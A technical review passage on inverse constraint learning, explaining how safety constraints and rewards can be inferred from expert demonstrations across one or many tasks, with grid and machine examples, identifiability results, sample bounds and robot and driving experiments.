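On the nine-cell grid, the route over the top was consistent with eight possible forbidden sets, which all contained the centre and differed only in the bottom row. Suppose the expert's next task is to carry something from the bottom-left cell to the bottom-right, and the expert goes straight through the bottom-middle cell. All three bottom cells must then be safe, so the only set that remains is the one that forbids just the centre. With only the first route, choosing that minimal constraint would have been a guess.

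Suppose instead that the expert goes up the left side, across the top and down the right, which takes six steps and enters every cell except the centre and the bottom-middle. The two-step route through the bottom-middle and the four-step route through the centre would both have been shorter, so both cells must be forbidden. Again, only one set of forbidden cells fits the demonstration, this time with two cells in it.

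A second task can therefore help in two ways. The expert may enter states that no earlier demonstration entered, which proves that they are safe, or may avoid a shortcut that the earlier task didn't offer, which proves that something on the shortcut is forbidden.

Some tasks add little or nothing. A trip from the top-left cell to the top-right uses only cells already known to be safe and has no shorter alternative. A trip from the bottom-left cell to the start proves one cell safe and leaves four sets possible. If one of the bottom corners is forbidden, nobody can carry anything between them, so there is no demonstration. Its absence would be a clue only if the learner knew that someone had wanted the task done.

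A second task can also correct a cost function that bans too little. Yue, Li and Liu's formula banned entering the centre from the start cell but not from the top-middle cell. If the second task is to go from the top-middle cell to the bottom-middle cell, the route through the centre takes two steps, while an expert who avoids the centre takes four. Moving down into the centre now has a positive reward advantage, so the formula bans that move too.

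Maximum-likelihood training still favors wide constraints when the demonstrations cover several tasks. The likelihood is highest when the constraint forbids every cell that no expert entered in any task, though there are fewer such cells than with a single task.

### The game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues built a method for several tasks on top of one for a single task. Let $J(\pi,f)$ be the expected total of a function $f$ when policy $\pi$ runs for $T$ steps, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of candidate cost functions that contains the true one, $c^*$. Rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1. The single-task problem is

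$$\min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{c\in\mathcal{F}}\ \big[J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big]\leq 0.$$

The solution is the policy that earns the most while costing no more than the expert's policy $\pi_E$ under any candidate.

They treat this as a game between a policy player and a constraint player. In each round, the policy player finds the best policy whose cost under the current cost function is no higher than the expert's. The constraint player then picks the cost function that maximises the cost of all the policies so far relative to the expert's. A regulariser, an extra term in this objective, keeps the cost function from changing too much between rounds. On the grid, the first policy goes through the centre, so the next cost function puts a cost there.

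The guarantee depends on the constraint player's regret, which measures how much better it would have done by choosing the best single cost function in hindsight and keeping it throughout. Let $\bar\epsilon$ be the average regret per round, on a scale where costs are divided by $T$. Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the cost functions chosen along the way leads to a policy $\pi$ with

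$$J(\pi,r)\geq J(\pi_E,r)\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,c^*)\leq J(\pi_E,c^*)+\bar\epsilon\,T.$$

The reward guarantee holds because the cost limit is always the expert's own cost, so the expert's policy is always within the limit and the best policy within it can't earn less than the expert's. The safety guarantee holds because $c^*$ was one of the candidates. If the policies had kept breaking the true constraint, $c^*$ would have separated them from the expert well and the regret would have been large. But with a suitable regulariser, the average regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue.

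Neither part of the proof requires the learned constraint to be correct or the expert to be optimal. But the guarantee covers only the task that the expert demonstrated, so a constraint that forbids the whole bottom row as well as the centre still satisfies it.

### The version for several tasks

With $K$ tasks, the learner has a reward and a set of demonstrations for each. The algorithm is:

1. Discard every cost function under which the expert in any task has a total cost above zero.
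2. For each task, find the best policy whose total cost under the current cost function is at most zero.
3. Choose the remaining cost function that best separates these policies from the experts, adding up the differences over all tasks and all rounds so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the cost function that does best on demonstrations held back for validation.

The limit is now zero instead of the expert's own cost, because a new task will have no expert whose cost the learner could copy.

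On the grid, step 1 keeps costs off the bottom row. Suppose the centre is already forbidden, the entropy-seeking learner takes the bottom route in half its runs of the first task, and both learner and expert cross the bottom row in the second task. The learner then visits each bottom cell 1.5 times for every expert visit, so step 3 alone would still favour putting a cost there. But if costs can't be negative, step 1 has already removed every cost function that puts a cost on a cell an expert used.

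In their experiments, Kim and colleagues train a neural network by regression, with a target of 1 for states the learner visited and −1 for states the expert visited. The network's output lies between 0 and 1, and their maps mark a cell as forbidden if its average output is above 0.5. The best-fitting network would output $2p-1$, or zero if that is negative, where $p$ is the learner's share of all visits to the cell. A cell is therefore marked as forbidden if the learner makes more than three quarters of the visits. With the first task alone, the learner makes all the visits to the bottom row, and the output is 1. Adding the second task lowers the learner's share to 60% and the output to 0.2, so the row is open.

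### How many experts would determine the cost function

Kim and colleagues also ask when several experts determine the true cost function. They treat each occupancy measure as a list of $|S||A|$ numbers that add up to 1. Total cost is linear in these numbers, so all policies exactly at the limit lie on a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. Since $d$ independent points determine a hyperplane in $d$ dimensions, they require $|S||A|$ optimal experts, all at the limit. Each expert's occupancy measure must lie in the interior of the set of possible occupancy measures, and none may be a mixture of the others. Their lemma states that, under these conditions, $c^*$ is the only vector, up to scaling, orthogonal to every difference $\rho_i-\rho_j$ between two experts' occupancy measures.

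The lemma can't be right as stated. Every occupancy measure sums to 1, so every difference sums to 0, and the all-ones vector is also orthogonal to every difference. The null space (the set of vectors orthogonal to all the differences) therefore has at least two dimensions, however many experts there are.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) had already described this problem for rewards. If all policies get the same total from some vector, as they always do from the all-ones vector, nobody can learn how much of that vector the hidden reward contains. This is harmless for a reward, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change which policy is best, but it matters for a cost with a fixed limit, because the addition can push a permitted policy over the limit.

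A machine with three settings illustrates the problem and its fix. The machine has one state, so the occupancy measure is the share of time it spends on each setting. The constraint is that average noise may not exceed 1.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pay for job A | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Pay for job B | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Expert's time on job A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert's time on job B | ½ | 0 | ½ |

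Both experts are exactly at the noise limit, and both would get more reward by running on high all the time. Their occupancy measures differ by (½, −1, ½), up to sign. A cost function is orthogonal to this difference whenever the cost of medium is midway between the other two. The real costs (0, 1, 2) satisfy this, but so do (5, 6, 7), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0), the last of which makes high the quietest setting.

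The remedy is to require each expert's cost to equal the limit, 1, instead of only requiring the costs to equal each other. Job A then fixes the cost of medium at 1, and job B requires the costs of low and high to add up to 2. The remaining candidates are $(1-x,\ 1,\ 1+x)$. If $x$ were zero or negative, running on high all the time would be permitted, and the experts would have done it. Every positive $x$ gives the same rule, that the machine may not spend more time on high than on low, so the constraint is identifiable. In Kim and colleagues' notation, where the limit is zero, the same remedy means looking for vectors orthogonal to the occupancy measures themselves instead of their differences. This rules out the all-ones vector, whose inner product with each occupancy measure is 1.

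Two experts were enough for three settings, although the lemma requires three experts. No suitable third expert exists, because every policy at the limit is a mixture of these two. Kim and colleagues illustrate their condition with two state-action pairs and two experts, but a machine with only two settings would have just one policy exactly at the limit.

The requirement that experts lie in the interior is also a problem. An interior policy uses every setting some of the time, while each expert in the table leaves at least one out. An optimal expert could mix all three only if all policies at the limit paid the same, as they would if the pay were 0, 1 and 2. But then the learner, who knows the pay, could infer the relative noise from the pay and a single expert. It is enough that each expert could have earned more by exceeding the limit, since an optimal expert in that position must use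 the whole allowance.

Under a hard constraint, a permitted policy never uses the forbidden state-action pairs, so it cannot be interior. Its total cost is also exactly zero, so the experts' occupancy measures show only that the pairs they used have zero cost. Evidence that any pair is forbidden still has to come from reward the experts gave up.

### What the flow equations leave open

When there are several states, the time an agent spends in each one has to match the time it spends arriving there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this condition as

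$$(E-\gamma P)^{\top}\rho=(1-\gamma)\,\nu_0,$$

where $\nu_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $E$ and $P$ are the operators from the formula for feasible costs. They use it to study unknown rewards under known constraints, but it applies equally when the reward is known and the constraint is not.

There is one equation per state, so if every state is reachable, the occupancy measures fill $|S||A|-|S|$ dimensions. The policies at the limit fill one fewer, so at most $|S||A|-|S|$ of them can be independent. With nine states and four actions in each, the lemma requires 36 experts, but only 27 can be independent. Even 27 would leave nine dimensions of cost functions. One is $c^*$, and the other eight are potential shaping terms, which move costs between the steps of a route.

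Demonstrations of more tasks under the same dynamics cannot remove the shaping terms, because these terms add the same amount to every policy's total. Demonstrations from experts who act under different dynamics can remove them. For unknown rewards, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which two experts with different dynamics or discount factors determine the reward up to a constant.

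Restricting the class of candidate functions can also remove ambiguities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward is exactly identifiable if it belongs to a class that does not overlap with the shaping terms and the constraint's costs. Their theorem assumes a regularised expert, such as one that maximises entropy. Similarly, if the cost is known to depend only on speed, the learner can reject cost functions that vary with position.

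Restricting the form of the unknown function can also reduce how much each expert has to demonstrate. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes the unknown rewards of many tasks are built from a few shared components. No single task then has to cover every state, but the tasks that visit each state must together vary in all the ways the components allow. In its experiments on synthetic environments, pooling the tasks recovered the correct direction of changes in reward where single-task estimates reversed it.

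### When tasks come from a known distribution

A learner may not need the whole cost function if future tasks resemble past ones. Kim and colleagues assume that tasks are independent draws from a fixed distribution, as a delivery robot's orders might be if its customers never changed. For each candidate $c$, let

$$V(c)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[J(\pi^{\tau},c)-J(\pi_E^{\tau},c)\big]$$

be the average, over tasks $\tau$, of how much more the learner's policy costs than the expert's. To estimate $V(c)$ to within $\varepsilon$ for all candidates at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner needs a number of tasks $K$ of order

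$$\log\!\Big(\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}\Big)\,\frac{(2T)^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The constant in their proof lets us calculate how many tasks are needed. For tasks of 100 steps, the 512 possible forbidden sets of the nine-cell grid, and 95% confidence, an error of at most 10 units of cost requires about 2,000 tasks, and an error of at most 1 unit requires about 200,000. The number of possible sets matters much less, because it appears inside a logarithm. With the 33 million possible sets of a 25-cell grid, an error of at most 10 units requires about 4,200 tasks.

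These estimates lead to a guarantee for new tasks. If $e=\varepsilon/T$ is the error per step, the proof shows that the learned policies incur on average at most $(\bar\epsilon+3e)T$ more cost than the experts' and earn at most $2eT$ less reward. With 200,000 tasks of 100 steps, the bounds are 3 units of extra cost, plus any regret remaining from training, and 2 units of lost reward. The theorem also assumes that the experts' average cost is within the limit and that every candidate constraint allows at least one policy.

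Ruling out badly over-conservative constraints takes fewer tasks. If a hard constraint would block the expert's route in more than 5% of tasks, the chance that it blocks the route in none of 181 sampled tasks is less than 1 in 10,000. With 512 candidates, the chance that at least one such constraint survives is below 5%. So after 181 tasks, the learner can be 95% confident that whichever surviving constraint it picks leaves the expert's route open in at least 95% of tasks.

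All these guarantees hold on average over the distribution that the tasks came from. If 999 of every 1,000 orders on the grid go from the start to the goal and one crosses the bottom row, a constraint that closes the bottom row is nearly perfect on average. If the robot then moves to a customer who only wants deliveries along the bottom, it fails every time. The average also hardly changes if the robot breaks a rule on one order in 1,000, even if that order takes it past a stairwell.

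### When the learner can choose the tasks

The learner needs far fewer tasks if it can choose what the expert demonstrates. Amin and colleagues consider an expert whose hidden reward, such as a concern for safety or the law, is the same in every task and adds to the task's known reward. They design an environment where the expert can either stay in a state or move to a reference state. The learner raises or lowers the known reward for staying and observes the expert's choice, which halves the range of possible hidden values with each task. It does this for all states at once, so if the hidden values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find them all to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

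If someone else chooses the tasks, the learner may never find the hidden reward, because the tasks may never test it. Amin and colleagues instead limit the number of mistakes. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal is clearly worse. With $d+1$ states and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the agent makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ mistakes, however the tasks are chosen. Some mistakes could be dangerous, so the method suits a system whose proposals a person checks before it acts.

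### Experiments with robots and a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task method on the simulated Ant robot, which earns reward for moving forward. In one experiment it had to keep its speed at or below 0.75, and in the other it had to stay on one side of a sloping line. The experts were agents trained with the true constraint. The learner received 20 expert trajectories and the form of each constraint, so it only had to find the speed limit or the slope.

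After ten rounds, the learned speed limit was off by 0.006 and the learned slope was correct to three decimal places. The learned policies earned slightly more than the experts. The policy's safety cost was lower than the expert's on the sloping-line task but about 22 units higher on the speed task.

Kim and colleagues compared this with their adaptation of Chou and colleagues' method, which was off by 0.246 for the speed limit and 0.311 for the slope. The comparison does not test the original method, because the adaptation changed how it worked. Sampling trajectories evenly was infeasible for tasks with over 1,000 steps and a 30-dimensional state, so the adaptation searched for better behaviour with reinforcement learning. It also replaced the integer program with regression and estimated the constraint only once. After one round, Kim and colleagues' estimate of the speed limit was no better,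 with an error of 0.249. Much of the advantage on that task therefore came from repeating the process.

They then added random noise to the experts' actions. The learner no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but its policies earned more reward than the noisy experts and were just as safe, as the theorem for a single task predicts.

The multi-task experiment used a maze of 100 cells, 36 of them walls. The robot could pass through the walls at a cost of 1 per step. There were ten tasks, one for each cell in the rightmost column, and the robot started from the top left or the bottom left. Kim and colleagues published maps of the constraints they inferred, and the table counts the errors in those maps.

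| Training data | Goal cells wrongly forbidden (of 10) | Safe cells wrongly forbidden (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 7 | 15 |
| Average of ten separate constraints | 6 | 16 |
| Maximum of ten separate constraints | 10 | 33 |
| All ten tasks together | 0 | 0 |

All four maps contain every true wall, so their only errors are false walls. The constraint learned from one task would have made seven of the ten tasks impossible. Training a separate constraint for each task and merging them afterwards didn't help, even though the ten constraints came from the same demonstrations as the joint one. A goal cell at the far end of the column may lie on only one expert's route, so up to nine of the ten constraints can forbid it and outweigh the one whose expert went there. Taking the maximum is even worse, because a single constraint is then enough to forbid a cell.

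Kim and colleagues did not report the minimum, which forbids a cell only if all ten constraints do. The minimum would keep every demonstrated cell open as long as each constraint permitted its own expert's route, but it could also open a wall that the learner had no reason to enter in some of the tasks. Joint training avoids having to choose how to combine the constraints, because it compares all the learner's visits with all the experts' visits to determine whether a cell is forbidden.

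The maze was an easier problem than one would expect from the robot's many joints, because a planner worked out the route on the grid of 100 cells and separately trained controllers moved the robot in each of four directions. The learner was also given each task's exact reward.

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) adapted the method to train safety filters, which change a controller's commands only when they would be dangerous. Instead of a reward, they use a reference controller that ignores safety, and they treat the expert's departures from it as evidence about the constraint. They point out that the learned constraint will forbid too much if the expert departs from the reference controller even where following it would be safe. Adding tasks would not fix this if the expert made the same unnecessary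 departures in all of them.

### Whether recovering the constraint is the right goal

Kim and colleagues call constraint recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems. Identifying a cost function means finding its value at every state-action pair, including pairs that an agent would have no reason to use in any future task. They instead give guarantees about how well the resulting policies perform, and these guarantees allow for imperfect experts and any kind of neural network. They also reject the opposite approach of treating all unseen behaviour as unsafe, because an agent that can only repeat what experts did may do very badly on a new task.

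Chou and colleagues argue that where safety is critical, an explicit description of the unsafe set is more useful than a penalty that an agent can trade off against other goals. They also want a constraint that holds for every task. Recovering constraints is still a common aim. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that one weakness of inverse constrained reinforcement learning is its lack of guarantees about how accurate the recovered constraints are.

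Kim and colleagues' approach is reasonable when future tasks come from the same source as the demonstrations, as in a warehouse that handles the same kinds of order every day. It is harder to justify for a household robot, because nobody can sample from the requests its owner will make in five years. A guarantee about particular states would still apply to those requests. But Chou and colleagues' guarantees often cover only a small part of the forbidden region, and they require experts who are optimal or within a known distance of optimal.

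The two positions are closer than the phrase "red herring" suggests. Chou and colleagues don't need to recover the whole constraint, because their method can report which states are certainly unsafe and leave the rest undecided. A robot with a new task needs to know only about the states that the task gives it a reason to enter. Kim and colleagues are right that this is less than full identification, but it is more than their guarantees provide, because those cover only the demonstrated tasks. In their maze experiment, all ten goals were also training tasks, so the reward and safety scores measure only how the constraint works for those ten. Judging how it would work for an eleventh requires looking at the map of recovered walls.

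## What can be recovered when the reward is unknown too

Most of the methods so far rely on knowing the expert's reward. Without it, a learner can't tell a prohibition from a dislike, as discussed in the first section. Suppose a courier always takes the main road, although a path through a park would save three minutes. Either the path is closed to couriers, or it is muddy and the courier would rather take three minutes longer than go through the mud.

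Raising the stakes can show that an action is allowed, but not that it is forbidden. If a law-abiding courier takes the path on a day when it saves 20 minutes, the path was never forbidden. If the courier still takes the road, either the path is forbidden or the courier dislikes it enough to give up 20 minutes to avoid it. In the maximum-entropy model, a prohibition is the limit of a growing dislike. As the penalty on the path rises, the probability of taking it falls towards zero, and no number of trips can distinguish a tiny probability from zero.

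Partial knowledge of the reward may be enough to recover a constraint. Chou and colleagues recovered a whole obstacle without knowing the exact task cost, because every cost they considered penalised long paths. If the reward could be anything, the demonstrations can always be explained without a constraint, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good.

### What an active constraint hides about the reward

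Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse of constraint inference. The learner knows the constraints and has to find the reward. Their main example has one state and two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. The expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, so without a constraint it would choose the second action with probability $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.88. A constraint limits that probability to 0.75, so the expert chooses the second action with probability exactly 0.75.

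A learner that ignored the limit would infer that the second action is worth $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$ more than the first, but one that accounts for it can infer only that the difference is at least 1.10. The true difference is 2, and a difference of 5 or 500 would produce the same behaviour, because the limit caps the expert's probability of choosing the second action at 0.75.

In general, the rewards that explain such an expert have the form

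$$r = \log\pi^E + (E-\gamma P)\eta + \sum_{i\ \text{active}}\xi_i\,c_i, \qquad \xi_i\geq 0,$$

when the entropy bonus has a weight of 1. The first term is the reward that would explain the expert's policy $\pi^E$ without any constraints. The second is potential shaping, where $\eta$ can be any function of the state. Without active constraints these two terms are all there is, so the expert reveals its reward up to potential shaping. Each active constraint then adds another unknown, because the learner can add any non-negative multiple of its cost function $c_i$ to the reward. In the example, the true reward is the unconstrained explanation plus 0.90 times the cost of the second action.

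The entropy bonus also matters, because it makes the expert take every action some of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour repeat the example without the limit and with a different bonus, under which the expert always chooses the second action. Its behaviour then shows only that the second action is worth at least 1 more than the first. When an expert never takes an action, its behaviour doesn't show whether that action is slightly worse or disastrous.

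If the limit is unknown too, the learner can't tell whether there is one. An expert that chooses the second action three quarters of the time might be at a limit, or might be unconstrained and value that action 1.10 more than the first. Several experts with different preferences would help, because twenty such people would be unlikely to all choose it exactly three quarters of the time unless a limit stopped them there.

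### What a transferable reward would require

The ambiguity does no harm while the limit stays in place. If someone lifts it, an agent with the true reward chooses the second action 88% of the time. An agent with an inferred reward difference of 1.10 still chooses it 75% of the time, and one with an inferred difference of 5 chooses it 99% of the time.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this problem is general for experts with an entropy bonus or a similar one. They show that all the rewards that explain an expert lead to the same behaviour, under any constraint limits and any dynamics close to the original ones, if and only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant added to every step.

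A learner that considers every possible reward can never meet this condition in an environment with more than one state, because potential shaping alone leaves one unknown number per state. To meet it, the learner has to restrict the possible rewards in advance, for example by assuming that only certain places carry any reward.

The experiment testing this used a grid of 36 cells, with strict limits on how much time the agent could spend in two groups of cells. One class of candidate rewards allowed rewards only in the 20 edge cells, a restriction that made the true reward identifiable. The other class allowed rewards in all 36 cells. The learner received the expert's exact occupancy measure, so none of the errors came from limited data. The table shows how far the resulting policy fell short of the best achievable value of the expert's objective.

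| Candidate rewards | Constraints during learning | Original limits | Limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cells only | Known | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| All cells | Known | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Edge cells only | Ignored | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| All cells | Ignored | 0.01 | 0.59 |

When the learner ignored the constraints, the more flexible class of reward functions did better under the original constraints but worse once they were removed. It was flexible enough to represent the constraints by assigning low reward to the forbidden states, so the agent kept avoiding those states after they were allowed.

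### Inferring preferences and prohibitions together

Shah and colleagues try to separate the two explanations by using experts who want different things but obey the same rules. In their test, experts cross a 6 × 6 grid. Some prefer grass and others prefer rocks, but water is forbidden to all of them. The learner receives 20 trajectories, ten from each type of expert. It has to be told that there are two types, but it isn't told which type produced each trajectory.

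The algorithm estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type, then adjusts each type's reward to fit its trajectories. It also adds forbidden cells one at a time, much as Scobee and Sastry do. It repeats these steps until the estimates converge.

The algorithm recovered the preferences for grass and rocks and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked some safe cells that neither type of expert had visited. Shah and colleagues warn that if the stopping threshold is too low, the algorithm will forbid cells that the experts merely disliked.

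The water cells were marked as forbidden, and water also had a negative weight in both types' rewards. Either could explain why the experts avoided water, and the data can't show which is right. Water has its own weight in the reward and all the water is forbidden, so a large enough negative weight predicts the same behaviour as a ban. Adding more types of expert would not help if they all avoided the water.

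Modelling the two types of expert separately made little difference to the inferred constraint. Over 50 repetitions, the mean squared error was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with one, and the standard deviations were larger than this difference. This makes sense, because the candidates for prohibition are the cells that no expert visited, and grouping the experts differently doesn't change which cells those are. Two earlier methods had errors of 0.25 and 0.36 in a separate comparison, but modelling the types separately probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the error is already down to 0.027 with one type.

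### Counting only mixtures of safe behaviour as safe

A learner can also infer constraints without estimating the reward, using only the fact that the demonstrations were safe. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) do this with a method called CoCoRL. They assume that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance to the next car. The expected cost of a policy then depends only on its feature expectations $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$, the expected discounted totals of these features.

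If two policies are within a cost limit, so is any mixture of them, because its cost is the weighted average of theirs. Given safe demonstrations $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, every policy in

$$\mathcal{S}=\Big\{\pi : \mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_i),\ \ \lambda_i\geq 0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i=1\Big\}$$

is therefore safe. This set is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the shape one would get by stretching a skin around their feature expectations. Its flat sides can serve as cost limits in an ordinary constrained problem, so the agent can plan for any new reward. The experts don't have to be optimal, and the learner doesn't need to know what they wanted.

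The machine with a noise limit from the previous section shows how cautious this is. One expert always ran it on medium, and the other ran it half the time on low and half on high. When the learner knew the pay for each job and that there was only one limit, it could infer the whole rule from these two experts, which is that the machine may not spend more time on high than on low. The convex hull of the same two experts permits only policies that spend exactly as much time on high as on low, so it forbids running the machine on low all the time, even though that is the quietest choice.

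Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the hull can be guaranteed safe. For any policy outside the hull, some set of costs and rewards makes all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. The machine might have a rule against running on low more than half the time, perhaps because the motor overheats. Knowing the reward would not by itself rule out such a rule, because an expert's policy that is optimal among many options is still optimal when some of the others are forbidden. The earlier learner could rule it out only because it also assumed a single limit.

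If a third expert always ran the machine on low, the hull of all three would be the true safe set, which contains exactly the policies that spend no more time on high than on low. But the three experts' demonstrations would not show that the set was complete, since a fourth expert might still do something outside the hull.

If experts are exactly optimal, rewards are also weighted sums of the features, and new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, the hull eventually contains a best policy for each new task. This is because the true safe set has a finite number of corners, each task has a best policy at one of them, and experts demonstrate the corners that are best for their tasks. For a safe set with three corners, like the machine's, the paper's bound is 244 demonstrations for a 95% chance that a new task loses no reward. For a set with 1,000 corners, it is about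 198,000.

Lindner and colleagues state a similar bound for experts who choose at random but favour better policies. The bound can't hold as written, because an expert who chooses from a continuous range of policies has no chance of choosing a corner exactly. The hull still gets closer to the true safe set as demonstrations accumulate, so the average loss shrinks towards zero.

### Why one penalty cannot serve several tasks

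Lindner and colleagues also explain why they don't use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that includes the rules. Their counterexample has one state, two actions and two limits, one for each action, which allow the agent to take that action at most half the time. The only permitted policy is to choose each action with probability one half.

For the coin toss to be optimal, an inferred reward must give both actions the same value. But then always taking the first action, which breaks a limit, is also optimal. An entropy bonus would fix this, because an agent rewarded for varying its actions would toss the coin if the rewards were equal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that, with such a bonus, any constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with a suitable penalty subtracted from the reward.

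However, the penalty still depends on the task, even with the entropy bonus. Suppose one expert's task gives a reward of 1 for either action, while another's gives 0 for the first action and 1 for the second. Both experts have to toss the coin. To explain the first expert, the penalties on the two actions must be equal, but to explain the second, the penalty on the second action must be larger by exactly 1. No single penalty can do both, even if the learner knows the rewards for each task.

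This is like the difference between a quota and a price in economics. The quota is the same for everyone, but the price that would produce the same behaviour rises with demand. In the example with the limit of 0.75, the equivalent of the price is a penalty on the second action, which must be 0.90 when the action's reward is 2 and 3.90 when it is 5.

### Tests on grids and at a road junction

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning. One averaged the rewards inferred from each demonstration, one inferred a shared penalty along with the separate rewards, and one was given the true rewards and inferred a shared penalty. The tests used grids of 100 cells, with 20 possible goals and 10 cells that limited how often the agent could visit. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe, and their reward approached the best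 a safe policy could achieve as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the other three methods learned safe policies, even the one given the true rewards.

A much simpler method did exactly as well as CoCoRL on these grids, even with new goals. It kept a perfect copy of every demonstrated policy and used the one that earned the most reward on the new task. When rewards are weighted sums of the features, the best policy in the convex hull of the demonstrations is always at a corner, and every corner is a demonstration. So on these grids, inferring the constraint does no better than choosing the best demonstration, as long as the dynamics stay the same.

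CoCoRL does help when the dynamics change. The demonstrations came from grids where 20% of moves went in a random direction, but the learner then had to act on grids where moves always succeeded. Policies copied from the demonstrations became unsafe because the same actions now led to different places. CoCoRL stayed safe because it sets limits on the feature totals and looks for a new policy that stays within those limits.

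The second set of tests simulated a car at a four-way junction. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL drove safely and earned a high reward. The policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, which also lower the reward, but broke rules that conflict with the reward, such as speed limits and minimum distances from other cars. CoCoRL also stayed safe when the other drivers changed from very defensive to very aggressive.

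Sometimes the planner found no policy inside CoCoRL's safe set, especially when that set was small. The car then stopped in front of the junction and stayed there, which was safe but earned no reward.

In another test, the learner saw only left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. CoCoRL managed this, while the copied policies did badly. But the features used for rewards and constraints included the car's goal, and no mixture of left and right turns goes straight on. A hull built from all the features would have forbidden the new task, so the learned constraint must not have restricted the goal. This relied on a sensible assumption about which features matter for safety, which could not have been learned from the demonstrations.

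Kim and colleagues object that treating all unseen behaviour as unsafe generalises poorly, and this partly applies to CoCoRL. On the grids, CoCoRL did no better than the best demonstration when only the goals changed. At the junction, it did much better than the copied policies on a new goal, but this depended on leaving the car's goal out of the constraint. But CoCoRL's guarantee covers every policy it permits on every task, while Kim and colleagues' guarantee for new tasks is an average over a fixed distribution. Because the hull is provably maximal, any method that permits more also needs a further assumption. Where a violation could kill someone, the more cautious method may be the better choice, even if it sometimes keeps the car from moving.

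The guarantee does not cover limits on features missing from the list, and a single unsafe demonstration makes part of the hull unsafe. The learner also has to estimate the feature expectations from a finite number of recordings, so its policies may exceed the limits slightly.

### Learning a constraint as a penalty

When there is only one task and its reward is known, a penalty may be all the learner needs. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the usual training problem, which has three nested parts:

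$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda\geq 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c).$$

The innermost part finds the best policy for a given penalty, the middle part adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ that enforces the constraint, and the outermost part adjusts the cost function $c$. But $\lambda$ and $c$ appear only as the product $\lambda c$, so a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 3 is the same as a cost of 3 with a multiplier of 1. If the class of cost functions includes every non-negative multiple of its members, the learner can therefore fix $\lambda$ at 1 and drop the middle part. The problem is then inverse reinforcement learning with a known reward and an unknown penalty.

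A network whose output must lie between 0 and 1 doesn't meet this condition, because doubling 0.8 takes it out of range. Hugessen and colleagues therefore use networks with a much wider or unlimited range of outputs.

This result is consistent with the coin-toss example. It concerns a policy and a penalty trained against each other until the policy matches the expert, and in that example the policy would end up tossing the coin. The problem arises when someone trains a new policy on the finished penalty.

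They compared the simpler approach with MECL, the maximum-entropy method, on the five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. A basic version had a lower violation rate than MECL on most of their summary statistics. An improved version also collected more reward before the first violation. This version used a penalty to keep costs low on the expert's own behaviour, estimated future reward and future cost separately, and periodically reset part of the network. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrated trajectories were unsafe, it did at least as well as MECL, though the difference in reward was statistically significant only at 20%.

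Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that their approach is better in every case. Results varied widely between runs, and the two methods used different algorithms to train their policies. When they ran the older approach with the newer algorithm, it performed poorly. The scores are also weak evidence of which constraint the robots learned, because a constraint that forbids too much can still produce perfect scores on its training task. The improved version would do little to prevent such a constraint, since it keeps costs low only where the expert went and lets them grow elsewhere.

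### Reusing the penalty somewhere else

Yue and colleagues compare penalties with explicit constraints when the environment changes. According to their upper bounds, a penalty takes fewer samples to learn because it only has to make the expert's actions the best choice. The learner doesn't need to determine whether each refused action would have earned slightly more or less.

This advantage disappears if the penalty is too small. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid of ten cells can go up through a forbidden cell or take a detour to the right. With a discount factor of 0.7 and a reward of 10 at the goal, going up is worth 4.9 and going right 2.4, so a penalty of 3 is enough to make the agent take the detour. In the new environment, the reward is 20 and some cells along the detour are slippery. Going right is now worth about 4.0, while going up is worth 9.8, or 6.8 after the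 penalty, so the agent goes through the forbidden cell.

The same pattern held on four grids of 49 cells. In the new environments, the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the share of random moves rose from 5% to 10%. Penalties were faster to learn in the original environments but led to violations in all four new ones, while the inferred constraints remained safe. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, raising the reward by 10% and adding some noise to the observations was enough to make the penalty fail.

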